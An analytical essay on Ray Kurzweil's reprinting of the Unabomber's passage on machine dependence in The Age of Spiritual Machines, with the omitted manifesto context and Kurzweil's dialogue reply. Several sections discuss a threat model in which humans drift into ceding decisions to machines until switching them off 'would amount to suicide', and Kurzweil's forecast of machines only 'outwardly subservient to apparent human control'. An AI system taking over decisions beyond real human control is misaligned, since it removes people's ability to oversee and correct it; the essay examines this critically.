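# Ray Kurzweil's use of the Unabomber's passage on machine dependence in The Age of Spiritual Machines

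## The passage and how the book presents it

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil reprinted three paragraphs, about 600 words, on what happens to people once machines can do everything better than they can. The paragraphs come from *Industrial Society and Its Future*, a 1995 essay against industrial technology commonly known as the Unabomber manifesto. Its author, Theodore Kaczynski, was by 1999 serving a life sentence for a series of mail bombings. His central claim in the paragraphs is that people will drift into machine dependence, a state in which they rely on machines' decisions so heavily that they cannot switch the machines off. Kurzweil took the claim seriously but rejected Kaczynski's remedy, and predicted in reply that humans will merge with their computers. The passage reached a much wider public in April 2000, when the computer scientist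 Bill Joy reprinted it in *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in Wired magazine.

Kurzweil had invented a reading machine for blind people and founded companies that made music synthesizers and dictation software. He had published an earlier book of forecasts, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, in 1990. *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, published by Viking in 1999, rests on what he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns, his claim that technology improves exponentially and will continue to do so. He expected computers to match the memory and speed of the human brain by about 2020, and the line between humans and computers to have blurred away by 2099. The Publishers Weekly reviewer called this vision utopian, which makes Kaczynski an odd choice of writer to quote in the book.

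Kaczynski had been an assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley before he resigned and moved to a cabin in the Montana woods. Between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people and wounded 23 with mail bombs, according to *The Unabomber's Ethics*, an academic paper on his case. The FBI did not know his name and called him the Unabomber, short for "University and Airline Bomber". In June 1995 he sent the manifesto to The New York Times and The Washington Post and threatened to mail another bomb, with intent to kill, unless one of them printed it. The Attorney General and the director of the FBI recommended publication. The Post ran the text as a pullout on 19 September, and the Times shared the cost. Kaczynski's brother recognised the style, and the FBI arrested Kaczynski in April 1996.

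Kaczynski signed the manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), as FC, for Freedom Club, according to the headnote to a later corrected copy. *Unabomber Condensed* (1995), an abridgement Agenda Publications issued the month after the Post printed the manifesto, includes his statement that publishers would probably have rejected the same text from a peaceful author, and that he had killed people to get it lasting attention.

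### The argument

Kaczynski starts by assuming that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do all things better than people do. Machines then do all the work, and human effort is no longer necessary. People either let the machines make decisions without oversight or keep control over them.

Kaczynski declines to predict what would happen if the machines made the decisions. He writes that nobody can guess how such machines would behave, so all one can say is that the human race would be at their mercy. The most important part of the passage is his answer to the natural objection that people would never be foolish enough to hand over all the power. He expects people to drift into giving up power, rather than surrender it in one deliberate act or have the machines seize it.

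In the passage, people drift into dependence on machines as society and its problems become more complex and machines become more intelligent. People let machines decide wherever this brings better results than deciding themselves. Eventually, the decisions needed to keep society running become too complex for any human to make intelligently. The machines are then in control in practice, regardless of who is legally in charge. People could still turn the machines off, but they would depend on them so completely that doing so "would amount to suicide".

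Kaczynski's scenario requires people to let their own competence lapse and keep no workable way of running the essentials without the machines. He assumes this more than he argues for it, though he hedges by writing that the human race "might easily" drift this far and that the final stage "may" come. The machines don't need to be hostile or even have aims of their own. People don't need to be stupid either, since each handover makes sense to those who agree to it, so appealing to human good sense is a weak answer. The drift also makes his two cases less separate than they first look, because a society that begins with humans in control can slide into one where machines are in control without anyone having chosen it.

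Kaczynski also considers the case in which people keep control of the machines. An ordinary man might then control his own car or personal computer, he writes, but a tiny elite would control the large systems. He thinks this is already true, and that full automation would change it in two ways. The elite would have better techniques for managing everyone else, and it would no longer need their work, which in his view would make the mass of people a useless burden.

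The elite's next step depends on its character. If it is ruthless, it may exterminate the rest. If it is humane, it may use propaganda, or other psychological or biological techniques, to lower the birth rate until the rest die out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" may instead look after everybody, meeting their physical needs, supervising the upbringing of their children, giving each of them a wholesome hobby and sending the dissatisfied for treatment. Kaczynski devotes about half of his last paragraph to this kindest outcome, and he plainly finds it repellent. He writes that the people in it may be happy but will not be free, and he compares their status to that of domestic animals.

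Kaczynski never considers that many people might share control of the large systems through elections, law or ownership, because he doesn't believe they share it now. A reader who thinks democracies do have some real control over big technical systems has a reason to reject the argument at this point. But that reader would still have to explain what keeps that control in place once nobody needs the voters' labour, and the passage is strongest on that question.

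### The power process

The ending relies on a term, "the power process," that the three paragraphs don't explain. Kaczynski writes that life under the kindly elite would be so purposeless that someone would have to engineer people, either to remove their need for the power process or to redirect it into a harmless hobby. He defines the term nearly 140 paragraphs earlier in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, where, writing as FC (1995), he describes a human need, probably biological in origin, to have goals, to work for them and to reach at least some of them. He adds that most people also need some degree of autonomy, meaning that the effort must be on their own initiative and under their own direction. People can meet this need by working together in a small group, but not by working under rigid orders from above.

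Kaczynski's main illustration is a man who can have anything just by wishing for it. The man enjoys himself at first, then becomes bored and demoralised, and may end up clinically depressed. Kaczynski thinks the same thing happened to leisured aristocracies for the same reason. Some aristocrats escaped boredom by pursuing artificial goals, which he calls a surrogate activity. His example is the Japanese emperor Hirohito, who became a distinguished marine biologist. A pursuit is a surrogate activity if the person would not feel seriously deprived without it when he had to spend most of his energy, in varied and interesting ways, on getting the necessities of life. Kaczynski thinks Hirohito would not have missed marine biology under those conditions.

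Kaczynski's argument about automation depends on sorting human drives by the effort it takes to satisfy them. Some take little effort, some take serious effort, and some stay unsatisfied however hard a person tries. The power process consists of satisfying the drives that take serious effort, which for early humans included the need for food and shelter. In an industrial society, Kaczynski argues, most people secure both by holding down a job, which takes little more than obedience. Machines that did all the work would remove even that. The wholesome hobbies in the passage are surrogate activities, which he holds are less satisfying than real goals for many if not most people. This is why he thinks people would have to be engineered to be happy, and why he refuses to count their happiness as a good result.

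The evidence in these paragraphs is anecdotal: bored nobles, Hirohito's scientific work, and a man in a thought experiment. Hirohito even seems to count against the theory, since he apparently did well with a surrogate activity, and Kaczynski concedes that not every leisured aristocrat becomes bored. Someone who doubts that people need the power process could see the kindly elite's world as something like a comfortable retirement, with a serious worry about who is in charge. But the argument about drift doesn't depend on the power process, so it could hold even if the psychology is wrong.

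Kurzweil's own prologue makes a point close to Kaczynski's example of a man who can have anything by wishing for it. It opens with an episode of the television series *The Twilight Zone*, as Kurzweil remembers it from childhood. A dead gambler wins every game he plays, grows desperate, asks to go to hell instead of heaven, and learns that he is already there. Kurzweil concludes that people like solving problems but do not want them all solved, or at least not too quickly.

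### How the passage stands on the page

The passage opens a section called "The New Luddite Challenge". The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and the word now covers anyone who opposes new technology. The section ends the main text of chapter eight, between pages 168 and 188 of the Viking hardcover, and is followed only by a dialogue between Kurzweil and an imagined reader. Dependence on machines is already a theme of the chapter, which Kurzweil introduces in the table of contents by remarking that few people would have noticed if all computers had stopped working in 1960, but that this was no longer true in 1999.

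Just before the heading, Kurzweil describes his companies and the satisfaction he takes in making devices for disabled people. Kaczynski's first sentence comes directly under the heading. Kurzweil doesn't introduce the passage or put it in quotation marks, and he omits the original's paragraph numbers. The attribution, a dash and the name Theodore Kaczynski, appears only after the third paragraph and includes neither the word "Unabomber" nor the manifesto's title.

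Kurzweil's own text follows, starting with the weavers of Nottingham. He writes ten paragraphs on the Luddites, jobs, schooling and the future of human skills before returning to Kaczynski. This time he refers to Kaczynski as the man quoted above, mentions the "Unabomber Manifesto" and gives its full title. An endnote there lists the month of publication, the two newspapers and a web address, but no paragraph numbers, so a reader who wanted to see the surrounding text had to search for it.

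Someone reading straight through could easily think Kurzweil wrote the opening of the passage. Its topic follows from the rest of the chapter, and Kaczynski wrote as "we", which sounds like an ordinary author's plural in a book of forecasts. According to Joy, readers of the book find out who wrote the passage only when they turn the page. By then they have read about 600 words of it. Joy first read the passage in a partial preprint in the autumn of 1998, but he later handed friends the book and watched their faces as they reached the name. Most American readers in 1999 would have recognized Kaczynski by name alone, a year after his case ended in a guilty plea.

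No evidence shows that Kurzweil planned to surprise readers by naming Kaczynski only after the passage. His usual format for epigraphs explains the layout. The short quotations at the heads of his chapters also give the text first, then a dash and a name; chapter nine, for instance, opens with lines from the artist Ben Shahn. The Kaczynski passage looks like a page-long epigraph, and Kurzweil may not have chosen where the page broke. In the dialogue at the end of the chapter, he explains why he quoted Kaczynski but doesn't discuss putting the name after the passage. With a two-line epigraph, readers see the name and the words together. Here they have time to follow the whole argument, and perhaps to agree with it, before they learn who wrote it.

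### What Kurzweil left out

The three paragraphs are numbers 172 to 174 of 232 and make up less than two per cent of the roughly 35,000-word text. Kurzweil reprinted them almost word for word, and the small differences don't affect the argument. In the Post's printing, people let machines make "more and more" of their decisions and cannot turn off "the machine". The book has "more" and "the machines". Joy's copy has the same differences, which suggests that they were already in Kurzweil's version and were not introduced by a later copyist. They may go back to the web copy cited in his endnote.

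The reprint leaves out context that changes how the passage reads. In paragraph 171, Kaczynski asks the reader to suppose that industrial society survives the next several decades, that its bugs get worked out, and that it functions smoothly. Paragraph 172 begins listing the possibilities that follow, so the machine scenarios describe industrial society succeeding. Without paragraph 171, they look like a warning about something that could go wrong on the way to success. The reprint still begins with the word "First", though it includes no second item from the list.

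In paragraph 175, Kaczynski supposes that the computer scientists fail to develop artificial intelligence, and he thinks that this turns out badly too. Machines still take over more of the simple tasks, and the number of people who cannot find work grows. Those who still have jobs need ever more training and must become more reliable, conforming and docile, until they resemble cells in a giant organism. In paragraph 176, he imagines a mixed outcome, which he calls contemptible, in which machines do the important work while people shine each other's shoes and wait on each other's tables.

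Kurzweil left these cases out for an innocent reason, since he expected artificial intelligence to succeed and was writing about what would follow. But without them a reader can't see that Kaczynski's objection does not depend on artificial intelligence. In paragraph 177 Kaczynski writes that he can imagine no plausible future for the industrial system more palatable than the ones he has described. He also predicts that genetic engineering will probably transform human beings beyond recognition within a few centuries. This is fairly close to Kurzweil's own forecast, but Kaczynski lists it among the things to be avoided. Two paragraphs later he concludes that it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system" and take the consequences.

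FC then says the tasks for the present are to promote social stress and instability and to spread an ideology hostile to technology, so that a revolution becomes possible once the system is weak enough. He leaves open whether the revolution would involve violence. Its only goal is to destroy the existing form of society, and he says he has no plan for a new one beyond the ideal of wild nature.

Without all this, Kaczynski sounds like a different sort of person in the three paragraphs. He seems worried about oversight, the concentration of power, and what people will do with themselves when there is no work. Reforms could address those worries by keeping humans competent to take over, spreading control more widely, and finding people something worth doing. But Kaczynski had ruled out reform on the first page of the manifesto, where he wrote that no modification of the system could stop it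 from depriving people of dignity and autonomy. The excerpt is also calm apart from the jab at liberals, while the full text has long stretches of abuse aimed at leftists and scientists. Agenda Publications made much longer extracts, about 15 per cent of the manifesto, and told readers in an editor's note how much was missing.

Kurzweil corrects this milder impression of Kaczynski when he returns to him ten paragraphs later. He writes that Kaczynski wants a simple return to nature, with the whole species giving up its technology. This is a fair account of Kaczynski's goal, but Kurzweil leaves out the revolution that was meant to achieve it, both in the section and in the dialogue that follows.

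## What Kurzweil granted and where he disagreed

Chapter eight closes with a dialogue between Kurzweil and an imagined reader who questions him. Her lines are in capitals, and he doesn't call her Molly until the end of the next chapter. Kurzweil wrote both parts, so he chose to print any remark of his that sounds like a slip, and he left out any objection she doesn't raise.

### What society already depends on

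Molly asks whether the drift Kaczynski describes has already happened. She is referring to the opening of the chapter, where Kurzweil imagines every computer stopping in 1999. The power grid would fail first. Most vehicles wouldn't run, telephones and television would stop working, and people couldn't collect their pay or withdraw money. Kurzweil answers that society is "certainly there with regard to the dependence" but not yet with regard to the machines' intelligence.

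Kaczynski, writing as FC, had used the same example. He asks readers to imagine the system without computers, to illustrate that a society can't give up an innovation once it has come to rely on it. So the two men agree about the present. But Kaczynski's last stage, where the decisions are beyond anyone's understanding, had not arrived in 1999. A bank then needed its computers to carry out rules that people had written and could read. Losing the machines would have been a disaster, though people would have known what to rebuild.

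Kurzweil seems to expect that stage too, or something near it. In the chapter's opening, he calls the computers of 1999 "dependable, docile, and dumb", and he predicts that only the dependability will last. He also makes fun of people who take comfort in being able to pull the plug, since in his view computers are already in a position to pull ours. His answer to what happens next is that humans merge with their computers, which he had proposed a page earlier. Molly doesn't press him on this and instead remarks on the quality of the passage.

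She says she was surprised by how coherent it was ("coherent" is Kurzweil's word), and he replies that the whole manifesto is "rather well written". He supports this by quoting James Q. Wilson, a political scientist at the University of California, who found the language "clear, precise and calm" and the argument subtle.

Wilson was arguing about whether Kaczynski was sane. In January 1998, Psychiatric Times' *Alleged Unabomber Puts Psychiatry on Trial* predicted that the case would most likely depend on the testimony of psychiatrists and psychologists. Wilson's article came out in The New York Times that year. *The Unabomber's Ethics* reproduces sentences in which he calls the manifesto carefully reasoned and argues that if a madman wrote it, then Rousseau, Thomas Paine and Karl Marx are "scarcely more sane". Wilson was one of the few people Kaczynski had named in the manifesto, according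 to Sydney Review of Books' *‘. . . tell them I’ve gone to America.’* The manifesto cites him as an eminent social scientist who wants society to "socialize" people more effectively, which Kaczynski opposed.

Wilson had no reason to flatter Kaczynski, so his praise is good evidence that Kaczynski could reason, though not that he was right. Wilson was a conservative, as Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested, One of the Longest Manhunts in FBI History Was Finally Over* notes, so he was not endorsing Kaczynski's conclusions when he ranked him with Marx. He was probably too generous about the style. He saw nothing in the manifesto resembling wild claims, yet FC advises revolutionaries to have as many children as they can, arguing that social attitudes are partly hereditary. The New Republic's *Ted Kaczynski Pleaded 'Guilty' To Being the Unabomber Sixteen Years Ago* called the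 same text "grandiose" and "rambling".

### The first objection to quoting him

Molly then asks why Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski at all. Kurzweil says the manifesto is as persuasive as anything else on the alienation, social dislocation and environmental injury that come with technology. The mention of environmental injury is odd, since FC says at the outset that he has written very little about it because other movements already cover it. Molly replies that this isn't her point. She doubts that the Luddites are happy to have Kaczynski as a symbol of their ideas, and she thinks Kurzweil is discrediting their movement by making him its spokesman.

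Her worry was realistic. The American writer Virginia Postrel, who wrote that the manifesto had gained its place in the Post "with the blood of scholars", traced its ideas to a line of intellectuals from John Ruskin to Jeremy Rifkin and Kirkpatrick Sale, none of whom had bombed anyone. A defender of technology can more easily avoid arguing with them when the best-known critic is a murderer.

Kurzweil concedes that the objection is legitimate. He supposes he could defend the long quotation as an example of violent Ludditism, which is worth examining because the movement began with violence and because machines pose a deep enough challenge that more violence is a strong possibility in the coming century. The forecast is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why he chose this text. The three paragraphs contain no threat or call to revolt. An author who wanted to illustrate violent Ludditism would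 have picked the paragraph where FC says that the factories should be destroyed and the technical books burned. Molly makes a similar point when she tells Kurzweil that he seemed to be offering more than an example of a fringe phenomenon. He immediately drops the defence and gives what looks like the real reason, that he was "surprised how much of Kaczynski's manifesto I agreed with".

That is a better reason for quoting someone, but it doesn't answer her objection. Kurzweil could have told readers at the start of the section who wrote the passage and that many critics of technology want nothing to do with its author.

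### Good parts and bad parts

To show what he agrees with, Kurzweil gives Molly a second quotation, paragraph 121 of the manifesto, and comments, "So far, so good." Kaczynski argues there that modern technology is a unified system whose parts all depend on one another, so nobody can throw out the bad parts and keep only the good. His example is medicine, where progress depends on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and advanced treatments need expensive equipment that only a rich and technologically progressive society can supply.

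The example shows that good things need a large technological base, but not that they need every bad thing the base makes possible. A hospital that depends on chemistry can still do without nerve gas. Kaczynski therefore needs another claim, which he makes a few pages later. He argues that any law or custom that holds a technology back will eventually break down, and the technology will still be available. This claim is about politics, and it is much easier to dispute than the one about hospitals.

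Kurzweil does not dispute this step, perhaps because he already believed it. In the dialogue at the end of chapter seven, Molly suggests not developing nanobots, microscopic robots that might multiply without end. Kurzweil tells her to explain that to an old woman whose crumbling bones the nanobots could treat. When Molly asks what will protect people from bioengineered weapons, he answers that more bioengineering will.

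Kurzweil may also have accepted more than he wanted. The quotation begins with the claim that the unity of technology is a further reason why no one can reform industrial society "in favor of freedom". Kaczynski uses this claim as one step in his case for revolution, in which he argues that small reforms fade and large ones have effects nobody can predict. Kurzweil approves of the paragraph as a whole and doesn't comment on the word "freedom".

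Kurzweil disagrees with Kaczynski's judgment that the bad parts of technology outweigh the good. He says that this isn't a crazy position, and that humanity may conceivably come to regret its technological path, but his "fundamental belief" is that the potential gains are worth the risk. He adds that this is "not a position I can easily demonstrate".

It would be hard for anyone to demonstrate, because the two men are counting different things. Earlier in the section Kurzweil reports that the number of American jobs rose from 12 million in 1870 to 126 million in 1998, that real output per head grew at least tenfold, and that life expectancy in the industrial countries has doubled in two centuries from about 37 years. Kaczynski could accept all of it. He grants the longer lives in his opening paragraph, and later writes that freedom and dignity matter more to many people than a long life or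 the avoidance of pain. By freedom he means control over the life-and-death matters of one's existence, alone or in a small group. In his view, more wealth doesn't make up for losing that control if the wealth comes from large organisations that people can't influence.

Kurzweil values technology mainly for the chance to expand people's minds and create knowledge, which he calls "an essential spiritual quest". When Molly asks about the gains, he lists wealth, health and longer lives, but tells her that these aren't his primary point. He borrows a description of the quest from the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, who called it audacious and, some would say, reckless. Kaczynski, writing as FC, used the same word when he accused technology's enthusiasts of taking everyone on "an utterly reckless ride into the unknown".

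Molly asks whether we are to risk the survival of the human race for this quest. "Yeah, basically", Kurzweil replies.

The answer is unusually frank but incomplete. Whether a gain is worth a risk depends on how large the risk is, and Kurzweil gives Molly no estimate. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction and a one-in-three chance would both fit what he says. Consent is also a problem, because most of the people who would die if the gamble failed have never heard of the quest, let alone agreed to it. Kurzweil half admits this when he adds that the material gains, not the spiritual ones, are "seducing society down this path". On his own account, then, people are accepting the risk for ordinary benefits, without sharing his reason for thinking it worthwhile, which is fairly close to the drift into dependence on machines that Kaczynski described.

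Kaczynski would also have denied that the quest was spiritual. FC describes science as largely a surrogate activity, which scientists pursue for fulfilment with little regard for human welfare. This is a guess about scientists' motives, and knowledge could be worth having whatever those motives are. But it's a decent argument against letting the people who most enjoy the research decide about its risks.

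### Whether terrorism works

Molly returns to the quotation and says she still isn't comfortable with Kaczynski, a confessed murderer, as a spokesman. Kurzweil is glad that Kaczynski is in prison and says his tactics deserve punishment, but that terrorism is unfortunately effective and survives for that reason. Molly disagrees because she thinks terrorism undermines the ideas it publicises by leading people to conclude that those ideas must be crazy.

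Kurzweil replies that people have more than one reaction, citing the "society of mind", the idea that a mind consists of many smaller parts. In his account, one part decides that because the Unabomber's acts were evil and crazy, his thesis must be too. Another reasons that a man who goes to such extremes must feel very strongly, so his view, or a more moderate version of it, may have some merit.

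There is some evidence for both of them. Sheptoski's *Ideology or Insanity?*, a study of press coverage, contrasts Kaczynski with Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Journalists tended to explain McVeigh's crimes by his politics and ideology rather than by mental illness, so Molly's rule doesn't hold for every terrorist. Weinstein, a political theorist, seems to have had both of Kurzweil's reactions in turn. He ignored the manifesto at first because his profession teaches scepticism towards ideas that circulate only because force backs them. He read it carefully after a student pressed him to look at it and a colleague handed him a copy.

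Kurzweil's reply is plausible as psychology but a poor defence of quoting Kaczynski, because strong feeling is no evidence that a view is true. Molly rightly compares the effect to Hitler's "big lie". In his best answer, Kurzweil grants the similarity but says that Hitler's tactics and views were both extreme, while a modern terrorist's views may or may not be. *The Unabomber's Ethics* makes the more general point that ideas aren't worthless just because they have moved someone to violence. But if readers should judge the argument on its merits, the bombs give them no reason to take it more seriously, and the second contingent is mistaken.

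Kurzweil's claim that terrorism is effective also invites the objection, which Molly never states outright, that quoting Kaczynski rewards him. Kaczynski said he had killed to get attention. Powers (1995) took the 850,000 copies of the manifesto that the newspapers printed as proof that terrorists can compel attention. According to Smithsonian Magazine, an ordinary book version sold several thousand copies. The historian Tenner, in *Bloody-Minded Philosophers*, grants that publication may have saved lives but calls it a dangerous precedent, citing a later gunman who tried to take hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters.

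One gunman is weak evidence about precedents. But Kurzweil's position did differ from the newspapers'. Nobody was threatening him, so he wasn't giving in to anyone, but he also had no lives to save by printing the passage. He had a good argument by a terrible author. Using it without naming Kaczynski would have been dishonest, so the real alternative to quoting him was to paraphrase the argument and credit him in a sentence. That would have given readers the idea and Kaczynski less of a platform.

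### No way back

Just before the dialogue, Kurzweil rejects Kaczynski's proposed return to nature as "neither compelling nor feasible", because too little nature is left and there are too many people. He repeats the point to Molly, who answers that technology is to blame for the shortage of nature and helped cause the population boom. He replies that, in that case, it is already too late.

Kurzweil's summary overstates the proposal a little, since Kaczynski distinguishes small-scale technology, which a village can maintain on its own, from technology that depends on large organisations. Water wheels and smiths' steel survived the fall of Rome, but the aqueducts fell into disrepair. Kaczynski expects refrigerators to be lost in the same way, and people to live as peasants, herdsmen, fishermen or hunters.

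Kaczynski had already conceded Kurzweil's point about population. He writes that the world can no longer feed itself without advanced technology and that many people will die if the system breaks down suddenly. He accepts those deaths, arguing that a later collapse would be worse because the system would be bigger. The size of the population therefore shows that abandoning advanced technology could kill a great many people, not that it is impossible. The obvious moral objection is that nobody has the right to impose that on them, but Kurzweil never makes it. His practical objection, that we are "stuck with technology", is a version of Kaczynski's own point about machines that people can't turn off.

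When Molly asks what he would do instead, Kurzweil says we shouldn't see the advance of technology as "just an impersonal, inexorable force". She reminds him that he has been calling it inexorable himself (the book's prologue is titled "An Inexorable Emergence"). He concedes this and says that nobody is going to stop technology, but that people can still shape its direction, as he has tried to do in his own work.

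The two statements can both be true. The Law of Accelerating Returns is about how fast technology improves, so people can still choose what to build with it. For example, in 1974 Kurzweil's company developed software that could read any style of print. He had no clear use for it until he sat next to a blind man on a plane, after which it became a reading machine. But the company then sold the same technology for commercial data entry, so he had chosen an early use without limiting the later ones. He doesn't seem to believe that such limits are possible. Writing about brain implants in chapter seven, he says that once a technology exists to overcome a disability, there is "no way to restrict its use" to that purpose.

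If that is right, and if the bad parts of technology come with the good, as paragraph 121 claims, then channelling technology can't mean keeping the good uses and preventing the bad ones. It could still mean developing the helpful uses first, or building defences before the weapons exist, and either might matter a great deal. Kaczynski was more hopeful than Kurzweil about stopping technology, which FC insists is not inevitable, but he had no hope of steering it. Kurzweil's advice is to "step through the forest carefully", but he doesn't tell Molly who should choose the path, or how they would keep to it if a more dangerous one were more profitable.

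## Whether merging with machines answers the argument

Kurzweil starts his answer to the passage with the weavers of Nottingham. They had made fine stockings and lace in family businesses for generations, he writes, until the power loom and other machines destroyed their livelihood and shifted economic power to the machines' owners. According to legend, their leader was Ned Ludd, a clumsy boy who had broken two machines by accident. In 1812 the weavers formed a secret army under "General" Ludd, and many factory owners gave in to their demands. The fighting then turned bloody, and the movement fell apart after the government jailed and hanged its prominent members.

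Kurzweil gets some of the Luddite history wrong. He dates the power loom to the early eighteenth century, but Edmund Cartwright patented his in 1785. The Nottingham Luddites mostly broke stocking frames, which their trade had used for about two hundred years. They objected to how the owners used the frames, which puts them closer to Kaczynski's worry about who controls the machines than Kurzweil suggests.

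Kurzweil is fairer to the Luddites about jobs. He writes that new jobs designing and selling machines were little comfort to weavers, since nobody retrained them for the work. He also acknowledges that the musicians' union complained when advertising agencies replaced live musicians with his company's synthesizers. The company replied that makers of industrial films, who could never afford an orchestra, were now paying for original music. This didn't satisfy the union, because most synthesizer players weren't members.

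### The skill ladder

Kurzweil says automation removes jobs at the bottom of a skill ladder and adds them at the top. About a third of Americans worked in farming at the start of the twentieth century, and about 3 per cent at the end. Yet total employment grew about tenfold between 1870 and 1998, to 126 million, which he describes as a rise from one third of the civilian population to two thirds. These fractions can't have the same base. Employment's share of the population did rise, but by less than he suggests, because the country had about 270 million people in 1998 and 126 million workers were a little under half of them. He gets near two thirds only by leaving out children.

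Schooling let people meet rising demands for skill. Only 2 per cent of American adults had a high-school diploma in 1870, against more than 80 per cent in the late 1990s, and the number of college students rose from 52,000 to 15 million. Kurzweil then asks what happens when the skills required exceed most people's abilities, and eventually everyone's. The Law of Accelerating Returns implies that the requirements will keep rising, and education "can only accomplish so much". He concludes that the species can keep pace only by gaining competence from its computers, so it must "merge with its technology".

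This argument supports Kaczynski until its last step. Kurzweil uses more than a century of statistics to show that people find new work when machines take their old jobs, then predicts that this pattern will end for anyone with an ordinary brain. He therefore accepts the passage's opening assumption that machines will do everything better than people.

The last step also shows only that people must merge if they want to keep up. They could instead stop competing and live on what the machines produce. Kurzweil doesn't discuss this option. Kaczynski does, in his picture of the kindly elite, and he hates it because nobody would have anything serious to do. If merger worked as Kurzweil describes, it would answer this complaint fairly well. Molly, reporting from 2099, is composing a symphony and choosing among thousands of business proposals, and she finds life "quite hard".

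Kurzweil expects the Luddite movement to shift its concern from livelihoods to what a human being is, and to do no better than before, because it lacks "a viable alternative agenda". This is a reason to expect the movement to lose, but not a reason to think it is mistaken. Kurzweil also considers only one alternative, Kaczynski's return to nature.

### The forecasts beside the passage

Chapters nine to twelve describe the world in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil never compares these forecasts with Kaczynski's premises, so the comparison here is an interpretation of his book.

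The drift into dependence that Kaczynski describes begins when people let machines make decisions because the machines make better ones. Kurzweil predicts that by 2019 people will make few decisions without significant help from machine intelligence. The law will still require a responsible human for each decision, even if a machine initiated it, but Kurzweil describes the machines as "outwardly subservient to apparent human control". The words "outwardly" and "apparent" suggest that he doubts the control is real.

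Next, the decisions become too complex for people to make. In 2029 Molly has a patent dispute before a magistrate that is a computer program. Officially it acts for a human judge, but the virtual magistrates make most of the decisions. Molly says there is "really no choice", since the issues are too complicated and human judges would take too long. The scene fits Kaczynski's argument. Kurzweil writes that by the same year people realise that ending civilisation's dependence on machine intelligence is "not possible", which is the last stage of the drift into dependence that Kaczynski describes.

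Merger has begun by then but is far from finished. Implants that improve memory and reasoning are only becoming available, and Molly, who has some, still needs three years of study to follow her committee's work. The magistrate has no human part. On Kurzweil's timetable, society therefore reaches Kaczynski's last stage while many of the machines are still separate from people. Merger doesn't prevent the dependence and can only change what it means afterwards.

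People depend on their hearts and can't switch them off, but nobody regards this as servitude. If machines became part of people in the same way, turning them off would still amount to suicide, but this would no longer be an objection to them. The best reading of Kurzweil's answer seems to be that he accepts the dependence and denies only that the machines are separate from us.

### Who controls the added parts

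The comparison with a heart holds only if people have the same relation to their implants as to their organs, and several of the book's jokes suggest they won't. In 2029 Molly sometimes feels something touching her when nothing is there, and Kurzweil guesses that a worker at the implant company is testing the equipment remotely. By 2099 she exists as software on the Web, and she mentions that 90 per cent of the Web's capacity once disappeared and nobody ever adequately explained why.

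Molly also has a recurring dream of walking through millions of empty buildings. It ends in dread, but then the feeling vanishes and she can't think about the dream. Kurzweil suggests that "some sort of antidepression algorithm" has started running and that it might be hard to override. Kaczynski had predicted that someone would have to engineer people to be content with purposeless lives. Molly's life isn't purposeless, and she may have agreed to the algorithm at some point. But something in her mind is managing her unhappiness, and she doesn't seem to know what it is.

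It's also unclear how much of the original person remains after merging. In 2099 Molly has merged with George, who began as her software assistant. When Kurzweil asks whether this is like a female spider devouring the male, she answers that George is "the big spider", and she is happy about this. A sceptic would reply that George, whose mind is much larger, might be the one speaking.

Merging with machines is a weaker answer to Kaczynski's other case, in which a tiny elite controls the large systems and no longer needs anyone else's work. Kurzweil predicts that by 2009 the skill ladder will have left an underclass behind, and that public assistance and general affluence will have "politically neutralized" it. This is a mild version of the kindly elite's world, and he presents it as a fairly good outcome. The underclass remains in 2019. By 2099 the people left behind are those who have kept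 their natural brains, whom Molly calls MOSHs, for "mostly original substrate humans". The law protects them and she speaks of them with respect. But their status is not very far from that of domestic animals, since anyone doing serious work has merged with machines, and people without implants cannot take a meaningful part in conversation with those who have them.

The MOSHs remain as they are by choice. Kurzweil grants that some people won't find merger appealing, and in his forecast they can refuse it. But refusing would exclude them from nearly everything that goes on in the society around them. Kaczynski makes the same point about cars, which were optional until people rebuilt their cities in a way that made walking impractical.

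Molly's remark that everyone gets whatever computation they want comes closest, in these chapters, to an answer about elites. If so, no small group could rule by hoarding computation. But abundance doesn't determine who makes the rules. Regulations in 2099 require at least three backup copies of every mind, with at least one under the authorities' control. The elite in Kaczynski's passage runs large systems of machines that people depend on. After merger, those systems would include people's own minds, so whoever ran them could have more power over everyone else than Kaczynski imagined.

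### The Florence Manifesto

Kaczynski reappears in Kurzweil's forecast for 2029, where Molly describes Remember York, a mostly peaceful anti-technology movement named after the 1813 trials of the Luddites at York. Its more strident factions treat the Florence Manifesto as a kind of bible. In this scenario, Kaczynski wrote the manifesto in pencil in prison at Florence, Colorado, and a guard smuggled it out before Kaczynski died. Molly finds it articulate and effective, particularly on the danger of microscopic engineered pathogens.

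In reality, Kaczynski published from prison without a smuggler. He explains how in prefaces reprinted in *Technological Slavery* (Kaczynski, 2022). He rushed out a first version of the book, dated 2007 in the preface, because the Bureau of Prisons had proposed rules that could have cut off his communications and a government lawyer wanted to confiscate his papers. The rules lapsed, and his communications stayed open. Volunteers typed his manuscripts, ordered books for him and looked things up. He died in June 2023, so Kurzweil was right that he would die before 2029.

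Kurzweil imagined a prisoner who warned about a specific technical danger. Kaczynski allowed for physical catastrophe but gave equal weight to the loss of human dignity, and he still wanted a revolution to bring down technological civilisation. The fictional prisoner's warning is easier to accommodate because a society can respond by building better defences against pathogens.

The opening pages of the second edition of Kaczynski's *Technological Slavery* include Joy's remark about showing the passage to his friends, so Kurzweil's quotation had become an advertisement for Kaczynski's own book.

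By 2099 the fictional movement has split. The Florence Manifesto's followers have vowed to stay unenhanced, but Molly has heard one of their leaders speak and is sure the leader has an implant. The York groups have merged with machines entirely and now campaign for the right to destroy every copy of one's own mind. The backup rules forbid this, so merged people can't turn themselves off. Kurzweil seems to mean the York groups as a joke about Luddites who can't survive without the technology they oppose.

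### A better than even chance

In the epilogue, Kurzweil calls merger the inevitable next step for any species that invents computers, then corrects himself because the species may destroy itself first. He lists nuclear war, self-replicating nanobots, robots that harm their makers, software viruses and engineered diseases as possible causes. He thinks a planet in the Earth's position has "a better than even chance of making it through", and adds that people have always accused him of optimism.

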